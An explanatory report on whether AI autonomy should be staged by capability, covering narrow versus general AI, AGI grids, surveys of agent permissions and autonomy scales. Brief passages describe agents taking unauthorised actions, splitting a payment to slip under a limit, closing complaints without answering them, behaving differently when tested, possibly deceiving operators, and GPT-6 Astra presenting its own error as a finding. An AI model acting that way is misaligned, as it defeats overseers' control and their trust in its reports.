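# Narrow and general AI as a basis for deciding how much autonomy AI systems get

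## The proposal and its premises

Organisations that use artificial intelligence have to decide how much a system may do before a person checks what it is doing. One proposal is to widen that freedom in stages, based on the system's breadth and skill. A narrow system is competent at one task or a small, clearly bounded set of tasks, while a general system is competent across most of the mental work people do, including learning new tasks. Skill is how well a system performs compared with others of the same kind. Engineers similarly grade driving automation in levels, and employers give a new employee more authority as they learn what that person can handle. People who accept the idea disagree about whether a more capable system should get more freedom, or less until its developer has shown that it is safe.

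Firms are already giving AI systems more autonomy. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) reported a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which 70% said they now let AI take decisions and actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. In a smaller survey covered in ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own*, half of the respondents had confirmed or suspected an unauthorised action by an AI agent in the past year. Some firms are reconsidering. Plumb's *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (2026) reported that the share of firms that let certain software changes go live on automated checks alone, or plan to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August.

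### Two systems in one firm

A hypothetical online retailer uses two AI systems to handle complaints. The first is a refund program that reads an order's price, its date, the reason the customer ticked and the number of earlier refunds, then either pays the customer or passes the case to a clerk. It cannot pay more than $50, write a letter or open another file. The second is a general agent that uses the kind of language model that powers chatbots and has access to the company's email, customer records and payment account. When a manager tells it to clear the week's complaints, it reads the letters, looks up the orders, works out what each person wants, replies and sends money.

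A customer asks for $40 back on a broken lamp. Which of the two systems should be free to pay without asking anyone?

Intuitively, the refund program seems the better candidate for autonomy, because the retailer can calculate the most it could lose in a day. If the program handles 200 requests and gets every one wrong at the $50 limit, the retailer loses $10,000 before anyone checks the totals the next morning. Nobody can calculate a maximum loss for the general agent without first listing everything it could do by combining its access to email, records and payments. It could pay a forged invoice, send one customer's address to another, or promise compensation that the retailer then owes.

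But suppose the customer's letter mentions that the lamp gave a child an electric shock. The refund program doesn't process the letter, so it pays $40 and closes the case. The general agent can recognise a dangerous product, hold the reply and alert a manager. Most people would rather leave a judgement call to an experienced colleague than to a form. By that intuition, the general agent should get more autonomy, and a person should oversee the refund program.

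Some of the contrast comes from how the retailer connected the two systems. If it gave the general agent only the refund program's payment tool, with the same $50 limit and 200 requests, the retailer's maximum loss in a day would again be $10,000. The vocabulary therefore has to distinguish what a system can access from how skilled it is.

### The terms

A model is a computer program, usually produced by learning from data, that turns inputs into outputs. A system is one or more models together with the parts that make them usable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, since it adds a chat interface, web access and other components.

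An agent is a system that takes actions towards a goal, usually over several steps and with tools such as a browser or a payment account. Definitions differ on whether an agent must act with little human oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) includes "little to no human oversight" in its definition. Under that definition, the retailer's general agent would stop being an agent once a clerk had to approve each payment. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) requires only that software containing one or more models acts within some environment. This second definition is more useful here because it leaves the amount of supervision open.

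Capability is what a system can do, and a capability level is a combined grade for its performance and generality. Autonomy is the extent to which a system acts without human involvement. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a highly autonomous agent as one that decides and executes on its own, and a less autonomous agent as one that pauses for approval at frequent checkpoints. Permitted autonomy is how much autonomy a system has authority to use, which may be less than it could manage. Operating limits restrict a system to certain tasks, places, tools and sums of money.

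Feng and colleagues show by example that an agent with more autonomy doesn't always have more power. An agent that can only call a calculator, but runs all day in the background with nobody watching, has high autonomy and very little power to affect anything. An agent with many tools that stops to ask its user for feedback has more power but less autonomy. The refund program resembles the calculator agent, while the general agent resembles the one with many tools if it has to ask before each payment.

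Oversight means that people check a system's actions and can stop or correct them. A clerk who reads the payment log a week later and cannot recover the money is not providing oversight. Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what its developers and users intend, which is different from competence. If the general agent misreads an invoice and pays the wrong sum, that is a failure of competence. If a manager asks it to reduce the number of open complaints and it marks them all as resolved without answering them, it has competently done something the manager did not intend, which is a failure of alignment.

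### The argument in four steps

Laid out step by step, the case for staging autonomy by capability has four premises.

1. People can sort AI systems by generality and performance.
2. People can divide autonomy into levels, and can set and enforce the level at which a system works.
3. A system's place in the sorting shows how safely it would act at each level of autonomy.
4. Experience with a system at one level is evidence about how it would act at the next.

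The conclusion is that permitted autonomy should follow capability level.

For premise 1, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, offer a grid with one column for narrow systems and one for general systems. Its rows rise from "emerging", about the level of an unskilled person, to "superhuman". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a general system of roughly human competence or better. The refund program belongs in the narrow column, possibly in a high row, because its one task is easy and clerks make typing errors. The general agent belongs in the general column, in a row that depends on how well it does most tasks rather than its best ones. Two firms could still place the same system in different rows, because Morris and colleagues left open which tasks count and what share of them a system must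 pass.

Premise 2 contains two claims, one about setting a level of autonomy and one about enforcing it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that levels of autonomy help people decide where and when an agent needs oversight, but that the field has no standard way to measure them. Enforcement is a more practical problem. Suppose the retailer wants the general agent to ask before it pays anyone more than $50. If the rule is only written in the agent's instructions, the agent may overlook it, or split a $90 payment into two payments under the limit. If the payment system tracks the total paid to each customer and refuses any unapproved transfer that would take it over $50, the rule holds whatever the agent does.

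Many firms do not seem to have the sturdier arrangement. In the survey of 1,100 decision-makers that Help Net Security reported, 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes, and only a quarter picked an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls. In the survey that ITPro covered, which was run by a security company that sells products for the problem, only 17.5% of respondents could automatically stop an agent that misbehaved in use. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) covers a third survey, of 3,600 business decision-makers at large companies. Among those whose companies had rolled AI out fast, a quarter reported having lost visibility, control or track of agents' permissions.

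Tests of autonomy may also just measure capability again. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. If an autonomy score is only a capability score under another name, the two will correlate perfectly, but the correlation will provide no evidence about safety.

The proposal depends most on premise 3, the link from capability to safety. How safely a system acts depends on how often it makes mistakes, whether it pursues what people intended, and how much damage a failure does. Capability affects each of these differently. A more skilled agent should misread fewer invoices, for example. Morris and colleagues expect the risk of botched tasks to shrink as general systems reach expert level, but at higher levels they worry that a system might deceive its operators in pursuit of a badly specified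 goal. A high place in the sorting could therefore mean that a system is safer or less safe, and the premise as stated does not settle which.

Premise 4 turns a one-off classification into a series of steps. Suppose a clerk reviews 1,000 of the general agent's payments and finds nothing wrong. This is real evidence that the agent is reliable, but by the usual statistical rule of thumb, its error rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. Even that estimate assumes that the clerk was paying attention, that later payments resemble the earlier ones, and that the agent behaves the same way once the clerk has gone. The last assumption may not hold, since Casper and colleagues report that some leading AI systems can recognise when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour.

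Capability is not part of premise 4. A firm could ignore the difference between narrow and general systems, start every system under close review and relax the review as that system's record grew. The refund program and the general agent would then go through the same stages, perhaps at different speeds. Anyone who wants those speeds to depend on capability also needs premise 3.

### Two opposite readings of "follow"

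On the permissive reading, an AI system may do more alone as it becomes more capable and general. The restrictive reading is that such progress should bring tighter limits, with the developer having to prove more before the system acts alone.

Morris and colleagues come nearest to the permissive reading. They describe higher levels of autonomy as "unlocked" by progress in capability. AI that helps only when a person calls on it, for example to summarise documents, becomes likely with expert narrow systems or emerging general ones, and full autonomy only with general systems at the exceptional or superhuman level. At the retailer, this approach would free the general agent from approvals as its model improved. It fits the refund program badly, because their table lists no narrow system at the fully autonomous level, yet such a program can pay customers all day without anyone's involvement.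 They also don't fully endorse the permissive rule, since they hold that capability makes more autonomy possible but designers may still choose less.

The clearest example of the restrictive reading is the Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), a campaigning organisation's proposal for binding law. Its requirements depend on how many of three properties a system has to a high degree. The properties are autonomy, generality and intelligence (meaning expert-level performance). A system with none of them faces no requirements, and a system with one needs a safety audit. For a system with two, national authorities must approve an assessment showing that the risk of major harm is below a set level. For a system with all three, they must certify a mathematical proof that the system meets its specification, including a kill switch that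 nobody can remove. A separate top tier bans systems above a certain amount of computing power until governments agree to lift the cap.

The refund program would face an audit at most. The general agent would probably need the proof if its model is as good as the leading ones of 2026. The retailer might still need the proof even if a clerk approved each payment, because the Future of Life Institute judges autonomy by what a system is able to do on its own, whether or not its owner allows it.

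The readings also differ on weak systems. Under the permissive reading, a general agent that attempts many kinds of task and does most of them badly stays under close supervision because it makes so many mistakes. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, put GPT-3, an early language model that was very general and often wrong, in the tier that needs only an audit. Each side can be right about the fact it relies on, since a better agent may well make fewer errors and also be harder to control. They disagree about which of these should decide how much the agent may do.

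### A designer's choice and a public rule

Feng and colleagues treat staging as a decision that one company makes about one product. They show that a developer can choose among five levels of autonomy for an agent even when its model, tools and surroundings stay fixed. In their example, a user asks an agent to explain the economic effects of generative AI. At the lowest level, the user plans the work and the agent suggests search terms. At the middle level, the agent plans and carries out the research, and consults the user on which areas to explore and which references to trust.

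Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe how the oil company ExxonMobil decides how much autonomy to give its AI systems. Reviewers first grade what a system can do, from C1 to C5, and that grade caps its autonomy. They then set the permitted level, from A1 to A5, by asking how much harm an error could do, whether anyone could undo it and who would answer for it. One system, which finds and repairs gaps in drilling data, rates C4 but works under supervision, at A3, because a bad repair can corrupt other data downstream. Another, which helps engineers review about 20,000 field reports a year, rates C3 and may only advise, at A2, because nobody can reverse a wrong decision about equipment once it is down a well. Zheng and colleagues also allow that a less capable system may get more autonomy than a stronger one if its scope is limited enough, as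 with the refund program.

A public rule is harder to design than a company's own rule because it has to bind firms that would rather not comply, cover uses that no official has seen, and give inspectors categories they can check. ExxonMobil's reviewers can find out whether a particular repair is reversible. A legislature writing for every company usually cannot, so it is tempted to use capability as a substitute for the local facts it lacks. The public version therefore depends much more on premises 1 and 3. The retailer could test its general agent on its own complaints instead of sorting systems into narrow and general. The case for a public rule anyway is that a mistake may harm people outside the firm who had no say in its choice.

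Feng and colleagues sketch an arrangement between the two, called an autonomy certificate. The developer would still choose its agent's level of autonomy, and an outside body would certify that level so that other developers knew what to expect before connecting their own systems to the agent.

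## What separates narrow AI from general AI

Premise 1 of the argument for staging is that people can sort AI systems by generality and performance. The online retailer's two systems are easy to sort because the refund program does one thing and the general agent can attempt most office work. Sorting is harder with a self-driving car, or with a language model whose owner lets it do only one job, partly because people use "narrow" and "general" in several senses. Some of these senses have little to do with how many tasks a system can perform.

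### Where the terms come from

An older pair of terms is "weak AI" and "strong AI", which the philosopher John Searle used in 1980 to separate two claims about minds. Weak AI is the claim that a computer is a useful tool for studying the mind. Strong AI is the claim that a computer with the right program really is a mind and understands things. Neither claim is about breadth, so a chess program that understood chess and nothing else would satisfy strong AI, while a system that did every office job without understanding any of it would not. Morris and colleagues leave Searle's question out of their classification because scientists have no agreed way to test a machine for consciousness. The terms' meanings have since shifted, and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) lists "weak AI" as a related term for narrow AI.

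Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technology to mean AI that rivals the human brain in complexity and speed and can do almost any industrial or military job that would otherwise need human intelligence. The term spread through other people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001, and that Ben Goertzel used it as a book title. The book's definition included the ability to learn to solve new kinds of problem and "autonomous self-control". OpenAI's charter also includes autonomy, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

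A definition of general AI used to grant autonomy in stages has to refer to tasks alone. If it included autonomy, a rule giving general systems more autonomy would be circular. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard.

### Three meanings of "narrow"

"Narrow" can describe a system's training, its competence or its permission. Narrow training means the developers trained the system for one task. Narrow competence means it can do only one task, or a small set of tasks, well enough to be useful. Narrow permission means its owner lets it do only one task.

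The refund program is narrow in every sense, but language models are not. Developers first train them on a single task, predicting the next word of a text. Aguirre thinks it is misleading to call them narrow for that reason, as some people do. Text records people doing sums, writing code and arguing about law, so a model has to learn something about all those activities to predict it well. Developers then train the model further by rewarding good answers to many kinds of request. The resulting model is broadly competent, though the retailer can still restrict it to handling refunds.

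A manager learns something different from each sense. A system's training history is a poor guide to what it can do now. Its permission describes what it will do as long as its controls work, and its competence describes what it could do if they failed. Premise 1 is about competence, which is the hardest of the three to measure.

### Measures of generality

Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to cover every task that a computer could pose. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they started from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they expressed it as a formula:

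Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent under test.
- μ is an environment, which means anything the agent can act on and get rewards from, such as a game or a queue of complaints.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could produce.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ, on a scale with a fixed maximum.
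- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces μ. A complicated environment needs a longer program.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's overall score.

An agent can score highly on this sum without being general. Suppose E holds only three environments, whose shortest programs are 2, 3 and 5 bits long, so their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist that collects the full reward in the simplest environment and nothing elsewhere scores 0.25, while a generalist that collects 60% of the reward in all three scores about 0.24. The specialist scores higher because the formula combines breadth and skill into one number and gives simple environments more weight.

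No one can calculate the score for a real system either, because no program can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the measure a theoretical definition, unsuitable for testing real agents directly. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out that the formula also works with a smaller set of environments. The score then depends on which environments are chosen.

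François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI series of AI tests, proposed in 2019 to measure learning instead of skill. His measure, "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, takes into account what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the new tasks differ from those it practised on. If one system plays a card game well after ten rounds and another needs ten million rounds to play equally well, the first is more intelligent by this measure. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) adopt a similar definition in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*.

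The newest of the tests, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system in unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so it has to work out both the goal and the rules. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* (2026), published when the test came out in March, explains that the score on each level is the number of actions a human player needed divided by the number the AI needed, with the result squared and capped at 100%. The human count comes from the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. An AI that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 gets 1%, so blind trial and error scores very little. Every leading model scored below 1% in March. By 17 November, the results table of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, showed GPT-6.2 at 100%.

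That is a real gain in learning on the spot, although the score counts only actions within the games and ignores how much training came before. The training may matter a good deal, because developers can train a model for a test of general learning as they can for any other skill. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had raised the record on ARC-AGI-3 from 7.8% to 30.2% in July. On Witness, a private test with similar puzzle games, the same model improved far less over its predecessor, and it did worse on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. The maker of Witness thought the pattern was consistent with training on puzzles of the same genre, but could not tell what data the developer had used.

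Another approach borrows from psychology. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult. Its test gives up to 10 points for each of ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities based on a century of test results. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 points for reasoning on new problems, and none for storing new long-term memories. As of August 2026, the paper's website still listed scores for only these two models.

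The total depends heavily on how the ten scores are combined. Hendrycks and colleagues take a plain average, but warn that a system with 90% overall and nothing for memory would have a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) penalises uneven profiles, which lowers GPT-5's total to about 24%. A geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, would give GPT-5 zero because one of its scores is zero. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that a system must match the adult on the full profile to count as AGI under this definition, so the models tested in 2025 fail however high their average is. It also notes that the definition doesn't specify whether a system may rely on a person's prompts, which matters for judging how it would manage alone.

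### The grid of performance and generality

Morris and colleagues' grid defines each of its five levels by comparison with people and does not measure breadth with a single number. Its examples date from September 2023.

| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
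| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, detectors of abusive comments | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator Imagen | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (the board game Go) | None |
| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold (proteins), Stockfish (chess) | None |

A general system's overall rating is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may do better on some. In 2023, ChatGPT wrote short essays at the Competent level but was at the Emerging level on most other tasks, so its overall rating was Emerging. Morris and colleagues also require a general system to be able to learn new skills and to know when to ask for help.

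The percentiles refer to people who already have the skill in question, so a system's English is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. In 2026, Burnell and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that includes Morris and Legg, proposed comparing systems instead with a representative sample of adults who have at least a secondary education. The same mediocre chess program would beat the median person in that sample, since many of them hardly play, but lose to the median club player.

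Another open choice is the share of tasks on which a general system must reach a level to be rated at that level. Morris and colleagues expect this share to be very high, though probably below 100%. Suppose the retailer tests its general agent on 100 tasks, and the agent is at least Expert on 60 of them, at least Competent on 85 and at least Emerging on 98. With these same results, the agent would be rated Expert if the required share were more than half, Competent if it were 80%, and Emerging if it were 95%.

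They would also have to agree on the list of tasks, including whether answering an angry customer in Portuguese is a separate task from answering one in English. An agent that handles languages well but reads photographs badly gets credit for another task each time someone splits the language work more finely. Morris and colleagues propose that outside groups keep adding tasks to the list, which would make it harder to game but would also move the line between narrow and general AI from year to year.

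### Hard cases

AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, comes closest to a clear-cut example of narrow AI. Its designers chose the training data and the structure of the network for that one problem. Morris and colleagues place it at the Superhuman level because it outperforms the world's top scientists at the task. Its results are useful in many branches of biology, but the program itself is still narrow and cannot plan an experiment or write up what a biologist finds.

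DeepMind's MuZero is harder to classify because its learning method is broad but each trained system is narrow. The method, published in 2020, learned chess, Go, the Japanese board game shogi and dozens of Atari video games without being given the rules. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the one that plays chess at a superhuman level cannot play Go. A rule about permission should be based on the trained system, since that is what acts, although a regulator can use the method to judge how cheaply a developer could produce the next one.

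Morris and colleagues say that a fully self-driving car would probably be an Exceptional or Superhuman narrow system. Driving is one job, but it includes many smaller ones, such as interpreting a police officer's gestures, guessing whether a child will run after a ball, and deciding what to do about a mattress in the road. The car's designers cannot list in advance everything it will meet, as they could list the pieces on a chessboard, but they can list what it does in response: it steers, accelerates, brakes and signals. The grid has no way to record that the car is narrow in its outputs but fairly open in its inputs.

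The meanings of "narrow" conflict most when a general model is confined to one job. Suppose the retailer puts its general agent on the refund desk, with the refund program's payment tool and its $50 limit. The agent's permissions are now narrow, but its competence is as broad as before, and it may well answer a customer who asks about tax law in the chat window. Morris and colleagues would still classify it as general, since they classify systems by what they could do and not by how their owners use them.

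The reverse case is a collection of narrow systems that together do everything. *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report by the engineer Eric Drexler, calls this "comprehensive AI services". Drexler argued that broad AI does not require a single agent that pursues goals of its own. It could instead be a growing stock of services, each of which performs a bounded task with bounded resources, such as translating, designing circuits or checking the designs. AI research also consists of tasks, so some of the services could develop new services when no existing one meets a need. The stock as a whole would then be general, including in its ability to learn, while every part stayed narrow.

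Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a system as a whole, with its tools and built-in modules, and by that approach the joined services count as general. It is more useful to ask what joins them. If a clerk at the retailer passes each complaint from a translation service to an order lookup and then to the refund program, the breadth comes from the clerk. If a language model passes the work along, it has to interpret the complaint, divide it into tasks and evaluate the results, so the collection does contain a general system. Classifying a system by its parts can also make a general system seem narrow. Some large language models send each input to specialised subsets of their own parameters, but nobody calls them narrow for that reason.

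### Placing a leading model

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, is among the most capable models on public sale. It clearly belongs in the general column, but which row it belongs in is much less clear.

The ARC-AGI-3 result suggests a high one, but that test's human baseline was a good beginner, while the grid compares systems with skilled adults. The score also depends on the software around the model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) reports that the previous version, GPT-6, scored 62.7% when the software let it carry forward only notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The GPT-6 figure in ARC Prize's main table matches the higher score, and GPT-6.2's 100% probably also comes from a run that preserved its reasoning.

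Hendrycks and colleagues would call this a "contortion", meaning that a system uses one strength to cover a weakness, in this case in memory. Burnell and colleagues would count the software as part of the system, though they admit that this is like calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator. Their approach is better for decisions about permission, because the retailer gives the whole system access to the payment account. Under this approach, however, a grade stops applying when someone changes the software around the model.

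Results on professional work are mixed. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including law, biology and chip design, but judged it bad at software engineering. They chose the fields where they expect advanced AI to matter most and left out others, such as government and real estate, so the overall ranking could have been different with another selection.

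Consistency also affects the grade. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported results from OpenAI in which the model answered 62.5% of the questions in a test on spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. Its average accuracy on a single attempt must therefore be between 62.5% and about 91%. It would be near the top of that range if the model were about equally likely to slip on any question, and near the bottom if it always got some questions right and others wrong. A percentile does not distinguish between these two patterns of error, though they would make the model very different to work with.

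Models score lowest on ordinary office work. Epoch AI, a research institute, tests models on jobs its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found in October that the best two models, one of them GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements the institute sets for its employees. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then treated those failures as a key finding about the models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with six models in November, and none met the employee standard.

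Competent is probably the fairest single grade for GPT-6.2 Astra. It should match the median skilled adult on more than half of any reasonable list of computer tasks, and on many it would be Expert or better. If the rule required it to match that adult on 95% of the tasks, the Epoch results could lower its grade to Emerging, the same as ChatGPT's in 2023. The grid would then show no progress over three years in which models improved enormously. A looser rule shows the progress but not the failures. A retailer who reads "Competent" would not learn that the agent can work out an unfamiliar ordering system by itself, or that it might mistake its own spreadsheet error for a fact about the customers.

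Burnell and colleagues in effect drop the single grade and propose a profile of ten faculties, such as attention, learning and social cognition. For each faculty, the profile shows what percentage of people the system outperforms, information that is lost in a single grade. They concede that several faculties lack good tests, and that researchers don't yet know how a weakness in one faculty affects real work. They also say that no such profile replaces a test on the actual job.

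### Whether the distinction is confused

Some researchers would object to using humans as the standard for general intelligence. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, has long held that human intelligence is not general, and he and Goldfeder, with other colleagues, make the case at length. They argue that evolution fitted people for a limited set of tasks that matter to survival, and that people mistake this set for the full range because they cannot perceive what they are unable to do. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, yet programs that are not especially hard to write play far better. On this account, Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it. Defining generality by what humans can do and then using humans as the example of it is circular.

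Goldfeder and colleagues' second argument rests on the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. A method can do better on some problems only by fitting them more closely, which makes it worse on others. They conclude that a truly general system is impossible, and that a specialist will usually beat a generalist with the same resources. They want the field to aim for systems that adapt quickly to any useful task, and to judge those systems by how fast they learn.

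Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues counter that nobody has enough of these, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

The reply is right about people but barely weakens premise 1. Most of the problems that the theorems average over have no pattern to find, like memorising an endless table of random digits, and employers and legislators don't care whether an AI system can solve them. A general practitioner is general compared with a heart surgeon, even though there are many conditions that neither can treat. Likewise, the retailer's agent is more general than its refund program, whatever fraction of all conceivable tasks the two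 can do. Goldfeder and colleagues rely on such comparisons themselves when they contrast a system that only folds proteins with one that also folds laundry.

Generality comes in degrees, and it also depends on the standard of performance, so calling a model "general" means little unless you name the standard. GPT-6.2 Astra can do nearly any computer task as well as an unskilled person, but there are far fewer that it can do better than every living human.

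Systems cannot always be ranked by their degree of generality, though. One system is plainly more general than another if it can do everything the other does and more. Neither AlphaFold nor a chatbot is more general in this sense, because each can do something the other cannot, so ranking them depends on how one counts tasks. People can therefore confidently tell the refund program from the general agent, but not a Competent general system from an Expert one. A rule that gave neighbouring grades different permissions would depend on differences that nobody can yet measure.

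### Predictable scope

Aguirre, who wants governments to restrict the most powerful general systems, offers another way to define narrow AI, based on predictability instead of percentiles. A system's scope (the areas it works in), its behaviour (the kinds of thing it does) and its results may each be predictable or not. With narrow AI, as with ordinary software, people know the scope and behaviour in advance, even when they cannot foresee the results. For example, everyone knows that a top chess program will play chess, but nobody can predict its moves, since anyone who could would be able to beat it. With general AI, all three can be unpredictable. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to generate text accurately, and the model developed abilities that its developers had neither predicted nor intended.

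For the retailer, the most useful part of the distinction is that the refund program has a short list of possible actions. A manager can use that list to calculate the worst the program could do in a day, without knowing which customers will get the money, how skilled the program is or which row of a grid it occupies.

A narrow AI system can take only a few kinds of action, but those actions can still be dangerous. A program that only trades shares can lose a firm's money very quickly, even when everyone involved knew exactly what kind of action it would take. Predictable scope lets people work out what is at stake before they grant autonomy, and sometimes they will find that the stakes are too high.

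If the retailer connects its general agent only to the refund tool, the agent can do just as few things as the refund program, but only while the controls work. If a faulty update connected both systems to the company's email account, the refund program would keep paying refunds because it can't use email, but nobody could predict what the agent would do with the account.

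## What autonomy means and how it is divided into levels

People use the word "autonomy" for what a system could do alone, what its owner lets it do alone, and what it does alone in practice, whatever its owner intended. A general agent that has only the refund tool, for example, could do much more alone than the retailer lets it do. Premise 2 of the argument for staging is that people can divide autonomy into levels, and can set and enforce the level at which a system works. Whether that is true depends partly on which kind of autonomy they mean.

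### Ability, permission and practice

Suppose the general agent could correctly settle 90 of every 100 complaints without help. The retailer lets it pay refunds of up to $50 without approval, which covers 60 of the complaints, and a clerk has to approve the other 40. The clerk falls behind and starts approving everything unread, so in practice the agent settles all 100 alone. Its autonomy is 90, 60 or 100, depending on whether you count the complaints it can settle correctly alone, the ones it is allowed to settle alone, or the ones it does settle alone.

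Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), call the ability to manage without help "self-sufficiency" and freedom from outside control "self-directedness". Their example is the early Mars rovers, which could do more by themselves than NASA allowed. Because a failure would have been very expensive, a large team of engineers directed the rovers closely. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance, and they call the opposite error, giving a machine more freedom than its abilities justify, over-trust. The retailer has both problems. Its rule makes a clerk check many complaints that the agent would get right, and once the clerk stops reading, the agent's ten mistakes go out unchecked. Under-reliance isn't always an error, though. Nobody can repair a rover on Mars, so NASA may have been right to pay for the engineers.

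What a system does alone in practice is hard to measure. *Defining AI Agents* includes a "human intervention rate", the share of tasks in which a supervisor steps in to approve, undo or correct something. An unread approval still counts as an intervention, so the rate at the retailer would be 40% whether or not the clerk read the complaints. A manager would have to check a sample of the approved cases to find out whether the clerk had read them.

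Staging changes permitted autonomy because that is the part of autonomy a firm can decide. Feng and colleagues use a similar definition of autonomy, the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user's involvement. They distinguish this from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Their example of a calculator agent that runs unwatched has very little agency.

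The retailer can adjust its agent's agency and autonomy separately. Disconnecting the email account reduces the agent's agency, and making it ask before each payment reduces its autonomy. Disconnecting the account works even if nobody is watching, while the approval rule depends on how well a person reviews each payment.

### Scales for machines and cars

Engineers divided autonomy into levels long before there were language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people control undersea vehicles from a distance, and proposed ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated the ten levels roughly as follows:

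1. The person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then acts.
7. It acts, then tells the person.
8. It acts, and tells the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and tells the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

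The step from 5 to 6 matters most to the retailer. If the clerk is at lunch, a payment waits at level 5 but goes out at level 6, where silence counts as consent. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the system tells the person afterwards. The scale therefore combines control over an action with information about it, and readers can't always tell from a single number which of them has changed.

Parasuraman and colleagues also split the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Each function gets its own level of automation. The general agent might read letters, look up orders and rank the complaints by urgency on its own, then suggest a refund for each and leave the payment to a clerk. It would be near the top of the scale for gathering and analysing information, at level 4 for choosing the refund, and at the bottom for paying it.

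The best-known scale today is for cars. SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued it in 2014 as standard J3016. The current version, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), has six levels, which differ in how much of the driving the person must do.

| Level | Name | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Gives warnings and momentary help, such as emergency braking | Drives |
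| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers, or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Partial | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and supervises |
| 3 | Conditional | Drives itself under set conditions | Takes over when the car asks |
| 4 | High | Drives itself under set conditions, and gets itself to safety if something fails | Need not take over |
| 5 | Full | The same, under all conditions | Need not take over |

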